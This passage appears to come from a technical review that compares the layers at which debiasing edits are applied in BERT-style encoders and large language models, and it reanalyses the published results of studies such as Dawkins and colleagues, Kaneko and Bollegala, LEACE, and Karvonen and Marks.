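| Edits reach back to | Strength (lower is better) | Distance (lower is better) | Fairness (higher is better) | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.307 | 0.705 | 0.04 | 88.9% |
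| Output representation | 0.308 | 0.597 | 0.12 | 84.6% |
| CLS vector after layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.532 | 0.14 | 86.8% |
| Tokens after layer 11 | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.65 | 83.7% |
| Queries, keys and values in layer 11 | 0.194 | 0.368 | 0.41 (a misprint, discussed below) | 84.8% |

Editing only the output representation did not improve Strength and barely improved fairness, which is consistent with the theoretical reasons to doubt late edits. Editing the CLS vector one step earlier helped slightly. Fairness improved greatly with edits at layer 11, the first point at which they reach ordinary words such as "doctor" and "woman". The model with a score of 0.65 reached parity on 133 of the 164 occupations and labelled 80% of the pairs neutral.

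Dawkins and colleagues also tested Sent-Debias, which Liang and colleagues had developed for sentence representations. It had almost no effect, with strength at 0.311, fairness still at 0.04 and SNLI accuracy at 89.0%. Sent-Debias is conceptually the same edit as Dawkins and colleagues' own hard projection at the output, which raised fairness to 0.12 and lowered accuracy by more than four points. They offer no explanation for the difference beyond details of implementation. Two versions of one edit at the same place can therefore differ by more than edits at neighbouring places do, so the choice of place only partly determines the result.

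The rank correlation between Strength and fairness was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, across all 74 edited models, the unedited model and Sent-Debias. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that a low StereoSet score is a poor reason to expect a model to behave fairly in an application, and that developers need test data for the specific bias they care about.

In all 37 pairs of models that differed only in whether the projection at the output was hard or soft (information-weighted), the soft version had the higher SNLI accuracy, by 5.8 points on average. At layer 11, a hard projection along two directions always gave the worst Strength, all else being equal. Adding the attention edit made Strength worse in the 8 models with this projection but improved it in the other 24.

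### Changing only the intervention point

The summary compares the four intervention points unevenly. It reports the best of 2 models at the output, 8 at layer 12, and 32 at each of the two inner points, so the inner points had more chances to produce a good result. Dawkins and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same test items on which they report results.

The paper's appendix lists every model, which allows a stricter comparison. The table below follows two series of models from the output inwards, all with one gender direction. The first series uses soft projections except in the attention edit, which is always hard, and the second uses only hard projections.

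| Edits reach back to | Soft: Strength | Soft: fairness | Soft: SNLI | Hard: Strength | Hard: fairness | Hard: SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.307 | 0.04 | 88.9% | 0.307 | 0.04 | 88.9% |
| Output representation | 0.315 | 0.07 | 88.5% | 0.308 | 0.12 | 84.6% |
| CLS vector after layer 12 | 0.310 | 0.10 | 87.4% | 0.288 | 0.14 | 80.4% |
| Tokens after layer 11 | 0.285 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 0.248 | 0.37 | 70.6% |
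| Queries, keys and values in layer 11 | 0.252 | 0.41 | 85.3% | 0.220 | 0.22 | 71.6% |

(The appendix prints a fairness of 0.12 for the soft edit at the output, but its accuracy of 0.472 times its parity of 0.146 is 0.07.)

In the soft series, each step inwards raised fairness and lowered accuracy, which fell by 3.6 points in total. Parity rose from 10% of occupations to 62%, with most of the gain at the two inner points. Strength got slightly worse at the output, then improved at each further step. The attention edit also produced most of the later improvement in Distance, lowering it from 0.620 to 0.462.

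The hard series did better on Strength but lost 18 points of accuracy by layer 11. At that point the attention edit reduced fairness from 0.37 to 0.22. So the published table supports the claim that inner edits remove more bias, but how useful the model remains depends heavily on how much of each component they remove.

Averages over all the settings show the same pattern. Mean fairness is about 0.10 for edits at the output, 0.11 at layer 12, 0.46 at layer 11 and 0.49 with attention, so the jump between layer 12 and layer 11 does not come from picking the best model from a larger group. Mean SNLI accuracy falls across the same four points, from 86.5% to 84.0%, 79.6% and 75.5%.

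### Does editing attention help?

According to the summary, attention edits give the lowest intrinsic bias but are less fair than token edits downstream (0.41 against 0.65). The full results are more favourable to attention edits.

The figure of 0.41 seems to be a copying error. It is the fairness of a model with the same settings but without the attention edit. The full table gives the edited model a fairness of 0.49, and its SNLI accuracy matches the 84.8% in the summary. The best attention model with a comparable accuracy, 85.0%, has a fairness of 0.53.

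The appendix labels the two pairs of settings behind these figures as layers 11 and 10, although the edits are at layers 11 and 12. The paper's remark about the 8 models that attention made worse is true only if the first pair is for layer 11, which leaves the second pair for layer 12.

The effect of the attention edit is clearest in pairs of models that differ only in that edit. Eight pairs have soft projections at both layer 11 and the output. In all eight, the attention edit raised fairness, by 0.01 to 0.23. The change in SNLI accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 3.3, with an average loss of 1.4. The two largest losses occurred with a hard projection along two directions at layer 12.

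The attention edit lowers accuracy more after a hard projection along one direction at layer 11. With a soft projection at the output, the edit lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.2 points and raised fairness in three of four pairs. With a hard projection at the output, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 4.8, and fairness fell in three of four pairs. These last comparisons are of little practical interest because the model had already lost 11 to 18 points of accuracy before the edit.

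Which of the two inner intervention points achieves better fairness then depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. The token-edited model with a fairness of 0.65 lost 5.2 points of accuracy, slightly more than the 5% that Dawkins and colleagues say they allow. It also exceeds the limit if 5% means a share of the original accuracy, because the loss was 5.8% by that measure. The next table gives the best fairness at each intervention point for several limits on accuracy loss.

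| SNLI loss allowed | Output representation | CLS vector after layer 12 | Tokens after layer 11 | Queries, keys and values in layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.32 | no model qualifies |
| 5 points | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 6 points | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 10 points | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 15 points | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

With a strict limit of five points, attention is well ahead. A token-edited model with a fairness of 0.41 misses that limit by 0.02 points, but would still be behind if it were included. The token edits lead with a limit of six points, and attention leads again with ten. The model that decides the published ranking exceeds the limit by about 0.2 points, or around 20 of the roughly 10,000 questions in the SNLI test. Fine-tuning BERT again from a different random start could easily reverse a difference that small.

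This study therefore does not seem to establish whether attention edits are better or worse downstream. There is much stronger evidence that both inner points outperform the two outer ones. Both inner points lead at every limit in the table from five points up, and the token edits still lead at three points. No edit confined to the output and the CLS vector reached a fairness above 0.14, however much accuracy it lost.

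### Why the two kinds of bias seem unrelated

Moving the edits inwards improves both Strength and fairness on average. Mean Strength falls from 0.312 at the output to 0.307, 0.280 and 0.259, while mean fairness rises. The correlation of 0.04 between the two measures therefore seems to come from the other settings, which affect them differently, rather than from intrinsic and downstream bias needing edits in different places.

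With the projection at the output, the hard version had better Strength but worse SNLI accuracy than the soft version in all 37 pairs. Someone who tuned the edit on StereoSet would therefore choose the hard version every time and get lower accuracy on the downstream task.

Fairness and Strength conflict even more at layer 11. A hard projection along two directions gave the highest average fairness of any setting without attention edits, 0.79, but also the worst average Strength, 0.298. With one direction, the averages were 0.52 and 0.257. The high fairness came with SNLI accuracies between 69.7% and 74.8%, so some of it may be due to a damaged model that answers "neutral" too readily. The second direction probably contains much besides gender, because it was estimated from so few sentence pairs.

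Pooling all the models mixes these opposing effects with the effect of the intervention point, which produces a correlation near zero. So Dawkins and colleagues are right to warn against tuning on StereoSet, but in their data it would not have been a bad guide for choosing where to intervene.

In the four models with a hard projection along one direction at layer 11 and no attention edit, accuracy was 5 to 13 points higher when the output projection was soft instead of hard, and fairness was also higher. Removing more at the output therefore made both worse in these models. Leaving the output unedited might have been better still, but all 74 models include an edit there.

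One possible reason is that fine-tuning leaves little in the output representation except information about the verdict. In a biased model, swapping the gender changes the verdict. If the gender direction came from the fine-tuned model, it would overlap with a direction the classifier needs, and removing all of it would also damage ordinary inferences.

### What editing after fine-tuning implies

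Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on inference questions before applying the projections, and they describe no further training. Layer 12, the pooler and the classifier had therefore learned to work with vectors from which nothing had been removed, and could not adapt to the change.

This probably makes the edits look more harmful than they need to be. Dev and colleagues lost no accuracy on SNLI when they kept their projection of BERT's input embeddings in place during fine-tuning. They edited the model at a different point and used a different gender direction (the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she"), so we can't infer from their result how much of the loss at layer 11 was avoidable. A model trained with the edit in place could also learn to get gender from somewhere else. We can't tell from the published results how the four intervention points would rank if the edits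 were kept in place during fine-tuning.

The comparison also lacks a control for general damage to the model, because Dawkins and colleagues report no projections along random directions. Dev and colleagues found that random projections in ELMo reduced bias about as much as gender projections. They suspected that the edits had destroyed some of the model's structure and that its answers had drifted towards "neutral". Such a drift would also raise Dawkins and colleagues' fairness score.

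This is a serious worry for the models that lost 15 points or more, but less so for the soft series, where the share of neutral answers on the occupation test rose from 38% to 66% while SNLI accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. A model that had come to prefer "neutral" indiscriminately should have lost more accuracy on SNLI, where about two thirds of the correct answers are not neutral. Dev and colleagues also ran the random control on BERT's input embeddings. The share of neutral answers fell by about one point when they applied random projections after fine-tuning, and by about ten when the projections were in place throughout.

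### What the design cannot separate

The edits accumulate, so the gain at layer 11 is the effect of adding token edits to a model that already has edits at layer 12 and the output. No model has edits at layer 11 alone. The token edits might produce this gain on their own, or they might need the later edits to remove any gender information that layer 12 restores.

The attention edit changes queries, keys and values instead of token representations, and it acts earlier than the token edit, before layer 11 has finished its computation. Either difference could explain its advantage on StereoSet. Projecting the token representations after layer 10 would have helped to separate the two explanations, because that edit also acts before layer 11 mixes the tokens but isn't limited to attention. Because the study edits queries, keys and values together, it also can't show whether the benefit comes from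 changing which tokens attend to which or from changing the information they pass on.

The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one 2018 model, one downstream task and one kind of bias. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much the results vary by chance. The procedure would be easy to extend, because finding the directions requires only a few sentences and a single pass through the model. Dawkins and colleagues note that it should carry over directly to relatives of BERT such as RoBERTa.

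The largest gap in the evidence on where to intervene is that Dawkins and colleagues did not edit layers 1 to 10. In the soft series, bias fell with each move to an earlier point in the model, including the last one they tried. Their results can't show whether this trend would continue in earlier layers or reverse as more of the layers after the edit could rebuild what it removed.

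## First, middle, last or all layers

Other researchers have edited the ten layers that Dawkins and colleagues did not, but they used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable with the Dawkins results.

### The first layer

Dev and colleagues found that editing ELMo's first layer alone worked better than editing all three. The order of the steps may help explain this. For the all-layer edit, they let ELMo compute all three layers before projecting gender out of each, so layers 2 and 3 had already used the gender information from layer 1. For the first-layer edit, they projected gender out before ELMo computed the other two layers.

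The two edits differ widely on a stricter measure, the share of sentence pairs for which the model gives "neutral" a probability above 0.7. The first-layer edit raised that share from 6.3% to 36.4%. The all-layer edit raised it only to 7.9%, below the 11.5% reached with random directions. The choice of layers may not explain the whole gap, because the edits also used different directions. The first-layer direction was the difference between "he" and "she", while the all-layer directions came from word vectors averaged over a million sentences.

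The first-layer edit worked only for gender. Dev and colleagues also tested pairs such as "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car", where the right answer is again "neutral". Projecting nationality out of ELMo's first layer lowered the share of confident neutral answers from 59.7% to 48.4%, and the same edit for religion also made the results worse. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that layers 2 and 3 put the bias back from context, more for nationality and religion than for gender.

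### First, last and all layers in five encoders

Kaneko and Bollegala varied depth more systematically. They fine-tuned BERT and four related models (RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA) to make the vectors of occupations and other stereotyped words perpendicular to those of gendered words. The loss for layer i is

L_i = sum over t, x and a of (v_i(a) · E_i(t, x))²

where t is a word such as "doctor", x is a sentence that contains it, and E_i(t, x) is its token representation at layer i. The word a is a gendered one such as "she", and v_i(a) is its average vector at layer i over all the sentences that contain it. A second loss, L_reg, preserves what the model has learned. It is the squared distance between the new and the original vectors, summed over every layer and every word in the sentences with gendered words. Training minimises

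L = 0.2 × L_i + 0.8 × L_reg

Kaneko and Bollegala applied L_i at the first layer, the last layer or all layers. The token version covers only the stereotyped word, while the sentence version covers every token in the sentence.

Unlike a projection, this training changes the model's weights, and a loss at the last layer can change those of every earlier layer. "Last layer" therefore refers only to where the loss measures gender, and the changes that reduce it may be anywhere in the network. The loss is also stricter than a projection along the difference between "he" and "she", because it penalises anything that "doctor" has in common with either word, including features that merely show the word refers to a person.

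To measure the result, they ran SEAT on the vectors of every layer and averaged the effect sizes. The table gives the averages for the token version, in the order first, last and all layers.

| Encoder | Career test | Mathematics test | Science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 / 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.22 / 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.46 |
| RoBERTa | 0.69 / 0.73 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.59 / 0.65 / 0.61 |
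| ALBERT | 0.54 / 1.15 / 0.46 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.60 / 0.24 |
| DistilBERT | 0.90 / 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.19 / −0.16 | 0.52 / 0.35 / 0.37 |
| ELECTRA | 0.28 / 0.34 / 0.21 | 0.13 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.21 / 0.18 |

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that debiasing only some layers is not enough. Training at all layers came closest to zero in 11 of the 15 cases. But five of those 11 are on the career test, and Kaneko and Bollegala had used development data from that test to tune the method. On the other two tests, training at all layers came closest in 6 of 10 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

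The averages can also mislead, because positive and negative scores cancel. BERT trained at the last layer has the best average on the mathematics test, 0.12, but its final layer alone scores −1.18, a strong association in the reverse direction, compared with 0.18 for the unedited model's final layer. Kaneko and Bollegala give no layer averages for the unedited models, so readers can use the table to rank the three options but not to tell how much bias any of them removed.

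For downstream bias, they compared their all-layer training of BERT with Dev and colleagues' first-layer projection on the occupation-gender inference test.

| Version of BERT | "Neutral" with probability of at least 0.7 | "Neutral" as the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 96.4% |
| All layers, random words | 87.0% | 96.4% |
| First-layer projection | 88.3% | 97.3% |
| All layers | 89.3% | 96.8% |

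The random version used the same training, but with target and gendered words drawn at random from the two lists combined. It gained 3.8 points on confident answers, compared with 6.1 for the real version, so more than half of the real version's gain may have little to do with gender. The remaining advantage over the first-layer projection is one point, and it reverses when all neutral answers are counted. The comparison also varies both the layers and the method, since Kaneko and Bollegala did not report results on this test for their own training at the first or last layer, so it is weak evidence for editing every layer.

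Dev and colleagues' unedited BERT gave confident neutral answers to only 20.9% of their sentence pairs, while Kaneko and Bollegala's unedited BERT did so for 83.2%. Dev and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on the inference dataset SNLI, and Kaneko and Bollegala on the more varied MNLI. The two sets of test sentences may differ too, but the choice of training data seems to have mattered far more than the choice of layer.

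The loss in accuracy depended on the encoder. With all-layer token training, BERT's average over five language tasks fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7. The choice of layers made little difference to RoBERTa, which scored 68.8 after first-layer training and 69.3 after last-layer training. It scored 66.5 when the training used random words, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused the loss, regardless of what it was meant to remove.

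### Choosing layers in the middle

A model with twelve layers has 4,095 possible sets of layers to edit, and Kaneko and Bollegala had tried three of them. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, looked for a better set by pruning, or switching weights off. They froze BERT's weights and attached a trainable score to each block of weights in the attention heads. A block stayed on only if its score exceeded a threshold. They then trained the scores on Kaneko and Bollegala's loss, assuming that any block the training switched off had contributed to the bias.

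When they pruned small square blocks, the first and last layers usually stayed denser than the others. When they pruned whole heads, most of the heads they removed were in intermediate layers. They then applied Kaneko and Bollegala's training to layers 1 to 4 of an unpruned BERT (counting from 0), leaving out layer 5, where the most heads had survived.

| Layers trained | Token version: stereotype score | Token version: language tasks | Sentence version: stereotype score | Sentence version: language tasks |
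|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 79.3 | 62.8 | 79.3 |
| All | 61.5 | 78.7 | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| Last | 60.9 | 78.6 | 61.6 | 78.7 |
| Layers 1 to 4 | 58.5 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 74.7 |

The stereotype score comes from StereoSet, where 50 is ideal. Training the middle layers gave the best stereotype score but the lowest accuracy in both versions. In the sentence version the trade-off was favourable, since the score was 3.4 points better than when training all layers and accuracy was only half a point lower. In the token version, training either the middle layers or the last layer improved the score by about 2.7 points for each point of accuracy lost, so the middle layers gave a larger improvement at about the same rate.

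The SEAT results are less favourable. After sentence-level training of the middle layers, the effect fell from 1.04 to 0.83 on the career test but rose from 0.18 to 0.49 on the mathematics test and from 0.81 to 0.92 on the science test. Joniak and Aizawa call their approach competitive, which seems fair for StereoSet only. They did not train any other set of four layers, so the gain might come from the number of layers rather than the pruning that selected them.

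Joniak and Aizawa's experiment also repeats Kaneko and Bollegala's procedure, and the results suggest that small differences between layers mean little. Kaneko and Bollegala reported 0.68 on the career test for BERT's final layer after all-layer token training. Joniak and Aizawa got 1.02, close to the unedited model's 1.04, and attribute such differences to the random seed. This 0.34 difference is as large as the widest gap between first, last and all layers in Kaneko and Bollegala's own token results for BERT's final layer.

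### Where gender is easiest to read

Another way to choose a layer is to look for the one that contains the most gender information. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) did this for BERT, RoBERTa and several other encoders, using the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They trained a classifier to predict gender from each layer's vectors and measured how much its predictions would shorten a code for the gender labels. A compression of 10 means the code becomes ten times shorter. Compression is higher when the classifier can learn from fewer examples, so it measures how accessible the gender information is as well as whether it is present.

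Compression followed a similar pattern in all the encoders. It fell through the early and middle layers, at one point below that of a network with random weights, and then rose to its highest value in the final layer, which was 23.08 in BERT-large.

Most debiasing methods barely changed this pattern. The exception was training BERT-large from scratch on text whose gendered words had been balanced by counterfactual substitution, which lowered the final value to 11.98. Training the finished model on the same data lowered it only to 20.34. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar judged Kaneko and Bollegala's training ineffective, although it had moved BERT-base closer to the ideal on two of three intrinsic bias tests. Scores based on a model's predictions can therefore improve while gender remains easy to detect in its vectors.

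The layer where information is easiest to read is not necessarily the layer where it most affects the model's predictions. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. This hurt BERT's word predictions only mildly until layer 8 and most at layer 11, whereas earlier work had found part of speech easiest to read in earlier layers. None of the studies compared here ran the same experiment for gender, so the high compression in the final layer doesn't show that editing that layer would reduce bias most.

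When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned the encoders to predict occupations, gender compression fell sharply, especially in the final layers. It often fell below that of a randomly initialised network trained on the same task. They suggest that much of the remaining bias may come from the classifier on top of the encoder. A profile of the pre-trained model is therefore a poor guide to the fine-tuned model that people will use.

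### Erasing a concept at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept that an early edit removes, one remedy is to erase the concept again after each later layer. Belrose and colleagues call this "concept scrubbing". They fit an eraser to the first layer's vectors, apply it, and run the edited vectors through the next part of the network. Then they fit a new eraser to the result and repeat the process to the end of the network. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model could leave part of the concept in place, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers produce.

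Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the older method of repeated training and projecting used in *Amnesic Probing*, reduces a model's output to gibberish when applied to several layers, according to Belrose and colleagues. They ran it for 20 rounds to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from a single layer of BERT. This deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common category. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, after which a linear classifier could do no better than guessing that category.

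They scrubbed part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. As a control, they erased random subspaces of the same size. The table gives results for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | No edit | Random subspaces | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
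| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Editing every layer evidently does little harm to prediction if the erased dimensions don't matter. Erasing part of speech did so much harm that Pythia 12B predicted worse than a rule based only on how common each token is. The harm also depended on the eraser. A similar method that ignores correlations between features raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24.

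Removing binary gender should harm performance much less, since it takes out one dimension per layer and most predictions depend on gender less than on grammar. Evidence on this comes from Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), who in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* scrubbed the speaker's gender from every layer of two speech recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They trained linear classifiers on each layer's input after erasure and on its output.

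After erasure, a linear classifier could barely detect gender in a layer's input, but the early layers restored it almost fully in their output. A nonlinear classifier could still find gender in the erased vectors, especially in the early layers, so those layers still had information from which to rebuild it. The recovery weakened with depth, and the last two layers could not rebuild gender at all. In these models, the early layers would therefore have undone a single linear erasure near the input almost at once.

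Krishnan and colleagues traced the difference to where the recognisers encode gender. In the early layers it is present throughout the recording, while in the last few it is concentrated in the first and last frames (short slices of audio). Scrubbing reduced HuBERT's accuracy more than Wav2Vec2's. On a standard set of audiobook recordings, Wav2Vec2's word error rate rose from 2.76% to 2.77%, while HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, which is 40% more errors. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether gender could still be recovered and how much accuracy fell, but they did not test for bias, since they did not report whether the error rates for men and women became more equal.

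### All-layer edits in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) give the clearest example of all-layer editing against bias in large language models, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview job applicants, using real résumés and changing only the signals of race and gender. The models showed little bias when prompts were short and told them not to discriminate. Adding ordinary details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10%, produced differences in interview rates between groups of up to 12 percentage points.

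These gaps favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, the reverse of the usual pattern in older models. Later audits found the same change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, while every model from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. A method that merely pushed decisions towards one group would be risky, because the right direction depends on the model.

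Karvonen and Marks instead move every applicant to a neutral point. At each layer they take the difference between the mean vectors of two groups, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one to get a direction u. They then replace every token's vector v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average components along u. They do this for race and gender together, at every token and every layer. A hard projection is the same edit with b set to 0, and it also deletes whatever component the two groups share. That was harmless enough in two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

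Dividing by standard deviations generally makes u differ from the plain difference in means, so this edit does not guarantee linear erasure. In practice, though, it usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5, in the four open models tested. The directions came from a synthetic dataset with explicit signals of race and gender, but the edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

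The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability, by between 0.10 points in Mistral Small 24B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates changed more. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this one seems too large for that. Raising a disfavoured group to the other group's rate lifts the average by half the gap, so even 12-point gaps in both race and gender would account for at most 12 of the 13.5 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone.

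Karvonen and Marks did not try editing fewer layers, so their result shows that editing all of them can work, but not whether it is necessary. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 before and after alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences. Their results hint that depth matters. Alignment hardly changed how race and gender affected the hiring decision in early layers, but it had a larger effect in deeper layers and the largest at the end. Editing only the early layers might still prevent the effect in deeper layers by removing the information they use, provided they could not rebuild it.

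### How many layers are enough

Editing a single layer has had more modest success. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched Gemma 2B for a subspace where swapping two applicants' values changed the decision in the same way as swapping their names. The best layers, out of 18, were 10 for university admissions and 12 for hiring. Averaging the values in this subspace across applicants reduced bias by 37% to 57%. The admissions subspace also helped with hiring, but rewording the admissions prompt or stating race outright could make the method fail.

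Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and got better results than Nguyen and Tan, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Karvonen and Marks also used much larger models, and they used one direction per attribute, while Nguyen and Tan used a subspace of 500 dimensions.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, involving dialect. It steers six models, either at the one layer that causal tests identify as most important or at four layers. On one of its measures, steering four randomly chosen layers worked better than steering that single layer in five of the six models, while steering the four middle layers worked better in only three. Spreading the edit across layers usually helped, but the choice of layers mattered more than their number.

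Editing more layers does not help if the edit misses what drives the model's decision. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's vectors into many separate features, to find features for race and switch them off. This had no effect on the output in three of five medical tasks and reduced the racial gap only marginally in the other two. Switching off such features in five layers at once, from the middle of the model onwards, did not improve the results, whereas simply telling the model to avoid bias significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks.

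## Final-layer debiasing when a classifier is trained on top

When Dawkins and colleagues edited only the CLS vector and output representation of a fine-tuned BERT, downstream bias barely fell. The best results for final-layer edits come from keeping the encoder's pre-trained weights and training a simple classifier on its final vectors.

### Erasing gender from biographies

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues ran the biographies from *Bias in Bios* through BERT without fine-tuning it. They erased gender from each biography's last-layer CLS vector, then used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the person's profession from the edited vector. Logistic regression could predict gender from the edited vectors no better than chance.

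To get a single figure for bias, they squared each profession's gap in true positive rates, averaged the squares and took the square root.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased vectors, classifier not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased vectors, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

(Belrose and colleagues write that they fitted the classifier in the second row to the erased vectors. But they report a refitted one separately, so the second row presumably describes the classifier trained on the original vectors.)

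Without refitting, the erasure more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by only two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392.

This setting suits a late edit. No encoder layers follow the edit, so none can rebuild the gender information it removes. The classifier is linear, and linear erasure is designed to stop linear classifiers. The encoder was also not trained to predict professions, so it probably combines gender with profession less before the edit than a fine-tuned encoder would.

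Refitting recovered 0.8 of the two lost points of accuracy, but it also brought back about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed. The old classifier had relied partly on the erased direction, but a refitted one can use other features that predict profession, some of which also differ between men and women in the same profession. This is possible because linear erasure does not equalise men's and women's averages within each profession.

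Suppose that 20 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women are surgeons, and that a feature averages 1 for male surgeons, −0.25 for other men, and 0 for all women. The feature averages 0 for men and 0 for women, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. But it averages 0.8 for surgeons and about −0.11 for everyone else, so a new classifier will use it and recognise male surgeons more easily than female ones.

A linear eraser that changes the representations less would not solve this problem, because Holsteg and colleagues' proof implies that its advantage disappears once someone trains a new linear classifier without regularisation.

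These results suggest training the classifier first and erasing gender afterwards. Dev and colleagues found the opposite for BERT's input embeddings, where the projection worked only if it was in place during fine-tuning. One possible reason is that gender helps a model classify the biographies, since most surgeons in them are men, but may seldom help it answer ordinary inference questions.

### Retraining the classifier can restore bias

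In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) changed the training data instead of the vectors, then tested whether this had changed the encoder or only the classifier on top.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original biographies and on three altered versions, with a linear classifier applied to the CLS vector. Subsampling drops biographies until each profession has as many men as women, oversampling repeats biographies until the numbers match, and scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words. They then froze the encoder and retrained only the classifier on the original data. The table gives averages over ten random seeds for the fine-tuned models. The gaps are the published sums divided by 28, the number of professions.

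| Fine-tuning data | Gender compression in the encoder | Average gap | Average gap after retraining | Correlation of gap with share of women | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points | 0.70 | 0.71 |

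Subsampling reduced bias the most, but retraining the classifier restored most of the bias it had removed. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial. Oversampling made gender easier to read from the encoder, and after retraining, the model was more biased than one that had never been debiased. Scrubbing reduced bias less than subsampling, but the reduction lasted after retraining. It was also the only method that greatly lowered compression, so gender became much harder to read from the encoder.

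In another experiment, they froze the pre-trained RoBERTa, which had a gender compression of 10.1, and trained only the linear classifier. Training it on the subsampled data instead of the original data cut the average gap from 11.0 to 5.8 points and the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning the whole model on subsampled data left about the same gap, but accuracy was three points higher. A classifier can therefore be much less biased even when its encoder holds a lot of gender information, provided that using gender does not help it fit its training data.

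Changing the training data can also change the encoder. For their second task, Orgad and colleagues trained models for coreference resolution and tested them on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun either fits or contradicts the stereotype of an occupation. With the original data, the models scored 6.6 points higher on the stereotypical sentences. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training examples reduced this difference to 2.3 points. After retraining on the original data, the difference rose to only 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model without debiasing.

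### Last-layer retraining as a remedy

Retraining the last layer can also remove bias if the new data are balanced. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose deep feature reweighting, which trains a network as usual, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. A group is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims.

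The main measure of success is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% but lowered its average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels, reached 69.9% for the worst group. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset where negation words such as "never" misleadingly suggest contradiction, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

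Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces good features for the task, but the last layer gives too much weight to misleading ones. They trained an image classifier on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. When the backgrounds varied, its accuracy was 38.4% on the group it classified worst. This rose to 94% when they replaced every background with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds looked like, even though its predictions relied heavily on the background.

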